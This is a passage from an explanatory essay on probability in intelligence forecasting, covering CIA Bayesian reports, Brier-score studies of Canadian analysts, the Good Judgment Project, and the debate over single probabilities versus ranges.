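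Every week in September, each analyst gave a new estimate by intuition. The analysts also listed the events of the past week that had influenced them, such as the absence of any call-up of Soviet reserves. The organisers merged these lists into one list of roughly independent events. Each analyst then judged how likely each event was to have really occurred, and how likely it was if an attack was coming and if one wasn't. A modified form of Bayes' theorem turned these answers into a second estimate, which became the prior for the following week.

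This procedure partly avoided Savage's problem, because nobody had to foresee everything that might happen. But the analysts had to judge how probable an event had been after they knew about it, which makes it easy to think it was always likely.

The Bayesian estimates were always lower than the intuitive ones for five of the six analysts, and always higher for Analyst B. No attack came, so an official would have done better to rely on the five analysts' Bayesian estimates than on their intuitive ones.

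This is very weak evidence that the method improved anyone's judgment, because a method with no insight would have done just as well if it produced lower numbers. An analyst who gave every possible war a 1% chance would have beaten all six, but those estimates would have been useless as warnings. The five successes also aren't five separate tests, since they all concern the same month and the same list of events. To distinguish better judgment from lower numbers, the CIA would have needed some attacks that did happen. Supporters of the method predicted that the Bayesian estimates would be the higher ones in those cases, but this could not be tested in September 1969 because none of the listed attacks happened.

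The analysts should have lowered their estimates as the month went on in any case. If an attack has a 20% chance of happening in September and is equally likely on any day, the chance falls to 11% after half the month passes without one. People also tend to underrate evidence, as they did with the spinning coins. Zlotnick describes experiments at the University of Michigan in which people's own likelihood ratios implied odds of 19 to 1 in favour of war, but they typically gave odds of 2 to 1. If the CIA's analysts were as cautious, using the theorem would have moved their estimates further in whichever direction their evidence pointed, which helps only if they judged the evidence correctly.

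Fisk valued the method as "a kind of accounting system" and didn't claim that it was a proven way to forecast. Before the experiment, analysts who disagreed would accuse one another of ignoring crucial facts, and nobody could check. Afterwards, anyone could see that Analyst B thought the Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin's visit to Peking was irrelevant, while Analyst E took it as a strong sign that there would be no war. Fisk didn't say which of them was right. The protest group and its critics could use the same method to find which evidence they disagree about, even if neither side trusts the final number.

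### Thirty days at a time in the Middle East

In the mid-1970s the CIA used Bayes' theorem in regular reports. Schweitzer's *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* describes three series, on North Vietnam, on the Soviet Union and China, and on Israel and its neighbours. The Middle East reports, which ran from autumn 1974 to June 1976, covered four hypotheses for the next 30 days: that Syria was planning a major attack on Israel, that Israel was planning to attack an Arab state, that Egypt was planning to disavow its disengagement agreement, or that nobody was planning major hostilities. Each analyst's probabilities had to add up to 100%, and most analysts initially gave the last hypothesis between 70% and 95%.

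Schweitzer knew that the four might overlap and that they did not cover everything. He quoted the Prussian general Moltke's remark that the enemy always has three courses open to him and usually takes the fourth.

On the first day of each round, analysts sent in every item of evidence they thought relevant. A coordinator merged the items into one list without saying who had sent what. By the next day, each analyst, working alone, had judged how probable every item was under each hypothesis. Schweitzer illustrates the calculation with two hypotheses. An analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that Israel is planning a major offensive against Syria within 30 days. The Israeli finance minister then says that the economy is in a state of war and scarcity. The analyst puts the chance of such a remark at 99% if Israel is planning an offensive and 80% if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 1.24, which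 raises the probability that Israel is planning an offensive from 10% to 12%.

That seems a sensible response to a gloomy speech. But eleven such remarks would raise the probability to 54% if the analyst treated them as independent, and a finance minister with a bad budget might make that many in a month. The 99% and 80% are also guesses, and nobody had a record of which finance ministers' speeches were followed by attacks. Schweitzer contrasts this with identifying military units in photographs, where the CIA had used the theorem successfully. A group of ten tanks might have a 90% chance of appearing if the unit is a motorised rifle battalion and a 10% chance if it is infantry. Analysts began by guessing these figures too, but they could later supplement the guesses by studying known units.

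Some analysts tried to manipulate the results. An analyst who was uneasy about the direction in which the theorem had moved his line on the published chart could choose his next likelihoods to push it back. Schweitzer says this was rare. His office responded by removing the names from the Bayesian chart and adding a separate chart of hunches, where analysts could give their opinions under their own names.

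His second appendix lists other reservations. The reports were at least three days old when they reached readers, which made them too slow for a crisis. Analysts mostly receive news of things that happen, so the method could easily miss the significance of a quiet week. The office partly fixed this by sometimes asking how likely it was, under each hypothesis, that only the listed events would occur. A few analysts needed constant retraining to think in probabilities.

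The 30-day limit caused a less obvious difficulty. Each report concerned a different month, so evidence from March might have no bearing on June. The office therefore dropped old evidence and recalculated from the analysts' intuitive starting probabilities, which it updated at intervals. This was reasonable, but it meant evidence could never accumulate for long enough to outweigh a poor starting estimate.

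Schweitzer admitted that the reports had successfully predicted only "non-events". He thought the Bayesian figures moved towards peace sooner than the analysts' intuitive estimates did, but a method that was always biased towards peace would have done so too. He also argued that if something happens after analysts gave it a 10% chance, their estimate wasn't necessarily wrong. That is true of a single estimate, but if they gave a 10% chance to each of 100 unrelated events and 40 happened, their estimates would clearly have been too low.

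### How to score hundreds of forecasts

The usual measure for a large set of forecasts is the Brier score. Count the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and then calculate:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. Some researchers add the squares for both outcomes, which doubles every score.

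| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.90 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |

Under this formula, analysts get the lowest, and therefore best, expected score by stating the probability they believe. An analyst who believes an event is 70% likely has an expected score of 0.21 if she says 70%, 0.25 if she hedges and says 50%, and 0.30 if she exaggerates and says 100%.

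Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts from reports by 15 Canadian government analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa. The reports date from March 2005 to December 2011. In one typical forecast, an analyst gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war in the next six months. Experts from outside the analysts' division worked out whether the events in the forecasts had happened.

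The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases, and their Brier score was 0.074. The score splits into three parts:

0.074 = 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016

The first part, 0.240, is the score a forecaster would get by giving the overall base rate for every event. The second is how much the analysts gained by distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't. The third is a penalty for poor calibration, the mismatch between the probabilities they gave and how often the events happened. The analysts were too cautious, and the best correction would have changed their 75% to 90% and their 25% to 10%.

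These figures are impressive, but 0.240 is an easy score to beat. Governments mostly carry on as before, so a person who always predicted no change might also have done well. The analysts' forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes, while those of the best experts in an earlier study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock explained about 20%. But the two groups answered different questions, and some of the gap may be because the analysts' questions were easier.

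Mandel and Barnes also had to leave out many forecasts. About 16% used words such as "could" or "might" with no number attached, and about a fifth of the rest were worded too loosely to say clearly whether they had come true. When the researchers counted the forecasts without numbers as 50% guesses, the score worsened only to 0.097. A similar test with the forecasts whose outcomes were unclear gave 0.090.

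A second study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017), examined 3,622 forecasts and could score 2,013 of them, all expressed in words. These were also accurate but too cautious. *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reviewed about ten years of this Canadian research and found that the analysts forecast well whether or not they used numbers. But the forecasts became substantially less accurate if readers had to decide for themselves what the words meant. Most intelligence organisations don't track their accuracy, so they don't know whether they could match the Canadians.

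### The Good Judgment Project

Between 2011 and 2015 the research arm of the US intelligence agencies ran forecasting tournaments with questions such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. The winner was the Good Judgment Project, whose researchers included Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. According to *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, by members of the project, the team had no statistical models for most of the questions and relied on volunteers.

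Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) report in *Developing expert political judgment* that the project randomly chose some volunteers for training that took less than an hour. The first item on the training checklist was to find comparison classes, another name for reference classes. In a later version, the project added instructions to consider an institution's norms and protocols and the preferences of those in power.

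Suppose a country has tested twelve missiles in the last three years, or one every three months on average. If tests come at random, the chance of at least one in the next month is 28%. The country then closes an area of sea to shipping, which the forecaster thinks is five times as likely if a test is coming as if one is not. The probability rises to 66%. The earlier tests are evidence about the next one, even though it may be unique in some respects.

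Training improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% compared with the untrained group. Because the project assigned people at random, this is good evidence that the training worked. But the training covered many things at once and the researchers didn't test them separately, so it's unclear whether base rates in particular were responsible.

The largest analysis of the project's data, *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018), covers 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 questions. It reports average Brier scores of 0.189 for untrained people working alone, 0.136 for trained people in teams, and 0.093 for "superforecasters", the top 2% in each year. Superforecasters generally stayed ahead in later years, which we wouldn't expect if they had just been lucky. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, which covers two years of the tournament, also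 found that people's forecasting skill was surprisingly consistent. Past accuracy therefore helps us judge how much weight to give a forecaster's next probability, as Knight suggested.

Friedman and colleagues wanted to know whether exact numbers were better than words. Vague words can certainly do harm. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30% but told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance". He thought this meant that the odds were good. The researchers took the volunteers' numbers and rounded them to the middle of the range that a vaguer expression would cover. The table gives the average increase in the Brier score, so a larger figure means a greater loss of accuracy:

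| How vague the forecast becomes | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Seven phrases with official definitions | 0.7% | 6% |
| Three levels (low, medium, high) | 12% | 236% |
| Two levels (likely, unlikely) | 31% | 562% |

The figures for superforecasters look enormous partly because their original scores were so low. If a forecaster says 97% and the event happens, she scores 0.0009. Rounding her forecast to 83%, the midpoint of the highest of the three levels, raises her score to 0.028, about 30 times as high but still very good. For most people, using seven well-defined phrases instead of exact percentages lost almost no accuracy. This is a strong argument against vague phrases like "a fair chance", but it gives little reason to ask an ordinary analyst to choose between 62% and 64%.

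The tournaments also tested only some kinds of question. On average, people made their forecasts 76 days before the question closed, so the results don't apply to what a government will do in ten years. Every question was about the future and had an answer that judges could eventually record, as "Will parliament pass the surveillance bill by March?" would. The tournaments didn't test questions like "Is the service watching our group?", which is about the present. The answer may also stay secret for decades, so hardly anyone can build up a record of answering such questions correctly.

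### One number or a range?

Friedman and Zeckhauser (2013), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, defend using numbers even where there is no record of similar cases. They accept that nobody could calculate the chance that bin Laden was in Abbottabad. The compound might have belonged to another terrorist, a drug dealer or a rich recluse. But they say that a person's degree of belief can always be put into numbers, and they describe a way to do it. The person chooses between two bets with the same prize. She wins the first if a certain foreign leader falls this year, and the second if she draws a red marble from an urn in which 30 of the 100 marbles are red. If she prefers the urn, she thinks the leader's chance of falling is at most 30%. Changing the number of red marbles until she has no preference reveals her probability. This answers the complaint that beliefs about single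 events can't be given numbers, though it doesn't make those beliefs any better informed.

They also argue that, for someone choosing what to do, a range of probabilities is no different from a single number. Suppose the president hears 40% from one adviser and 80% from another, and finds them equally credible. He is like a person drawing a marble from one of two urns picked at random, one with 40% red marbles and the other with 80%. The chance of drawing red is 60%, and if the president acts as though his probability were lower, he gives the first adviser extra weight without a reason.

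Friedman and Zeckhauser say that Obama settled on about 50-50, but Kay thinks Obama meant only that he had to decide without knowing. Bin Laden was there, so the CIA team leader's 95% gets the best Brier score of anyone in the room. But one outcome doesn't prove that he had the best judgment, just as the quiet September of 1969 didn't prove the value of Bayes' theorem.

Two identical probabilities can differ in how much new evidence would change them, which Friedman and Zeckhauser call responsiveness. Suppose the president could draw one marble from an urn, put it back and then bet on the next draw. If he knows that 60% of the marbles are red, the first draw doesn't change his estimate. If the urn is equally likely to have 40% or 80% red marbles, drawing a red one raises his estimate for the next draw from 60% to 67%, and drawing a black one lowers it to 50%. Friedman and Zeckhauser recommend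 giving a leader a single probability and a statement of its responsiveness, which helps the leader decide whether to act now or wait for more intelligence.

### When a range settles the decision

Imprecise probability is a middle position between refusing to give a number and giving exactly one. On this view, a person's opinion can be a set of probabilities, such as the range from 1% to 4% for the benefit office's fraud rate.

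Suppose the protest group sees a stranger photographing the people who arrive at its meetings. Its members think the prior probability that the intelligence service is watching them is somewhere between 0.1% and 5%, because they can't agree on a reference class. They think the photographer is between 3 and 30 times as likely to appear if the service is watching. These are the posteriors at the extremes:

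| Prior | Likelihood ratio of 3 | Likelihood ratio of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 3% |
| 5% | 14% | 61% |

The answer is anywhere from 0.3% to 61%, which sounds like no answer at all. Whether it is useful depends on what the group has to decide. If a search of its office costs £1,000 and would prevent £10,000 of harm if the service is watching, the search is worthwhile when the probability is above 10%. With invented thresholds for two other choices, the range gives these results:

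| Choice | Worthwhile above | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to encrypted messages | 0.1% | Switch |
| Pay for a search of the office | 10% | Undecided |
| Accuse the service in public | 75% | Don't accuse |

So the group can settle two of its three questions without agreeing on a probability. For the third, the disagreement about the prior matters more than the one about the likelihood ratio. If the members agreed that the prior was 5%, the posterior would be at least 14% and the search would be worthwhile. If they agreed on 0.1%, the posterior would be at most 3% and the search would not be worth the money. Agreeing on either extreme for the likelihood ratio would not settle the question. They should therefore spend their time on how often services watch groups like theirs rather than on the photographer.

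Ranges soon become too wide to be useful as people add uncertain evidence. If a second, independent sign also had a likelihood ratio of between 3 and 30, the posterior would lie between 0.9% and 98%. The extremes would be right only if the group had misjudged everything in the same direction, which is unlikely, but a range alone doesn't show that they are less likely than the values between them. If someone considers every prior from 0% to 100%, no finite likelihood ratio will narrow her range.

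Critics reply that a range only moves the arbitrariness to its limits, since a person who can't justify a prior of 2% can't justify limits of exactly 0.1% and 5% either. This is a fair criticism, but often the exact limits don't matter. Even with the higher likelihood ratio, a public accusation would be worthwhile only if the prior were above 9%, so choosing an upper limit of 5% or 6% doesn't change that decision.

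A range is less helpful for deciding on the search, because the group must either pay for it or not. Friedman and Zeckhauser would take the midpoint if every value in the range were equally plausible. The midpoint of 0.3% and 61% is 31%, which favours the search. But the midpoint depends on the scale. On a logarithmic scale of odds, it is 6%, which does not favour the search. The evidence gives no reason to prefer either scale, so the single number can be as arbitrary as the limits of the range.

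A range also makes it easier to avoid blame. An analyst who says "between 0.3% and 61%" will look reasonable whether or not the service turns out to be watching, and nobody can calculate a Brier score for her answer. For others to check her judgment over time, she has to give a single number as well.
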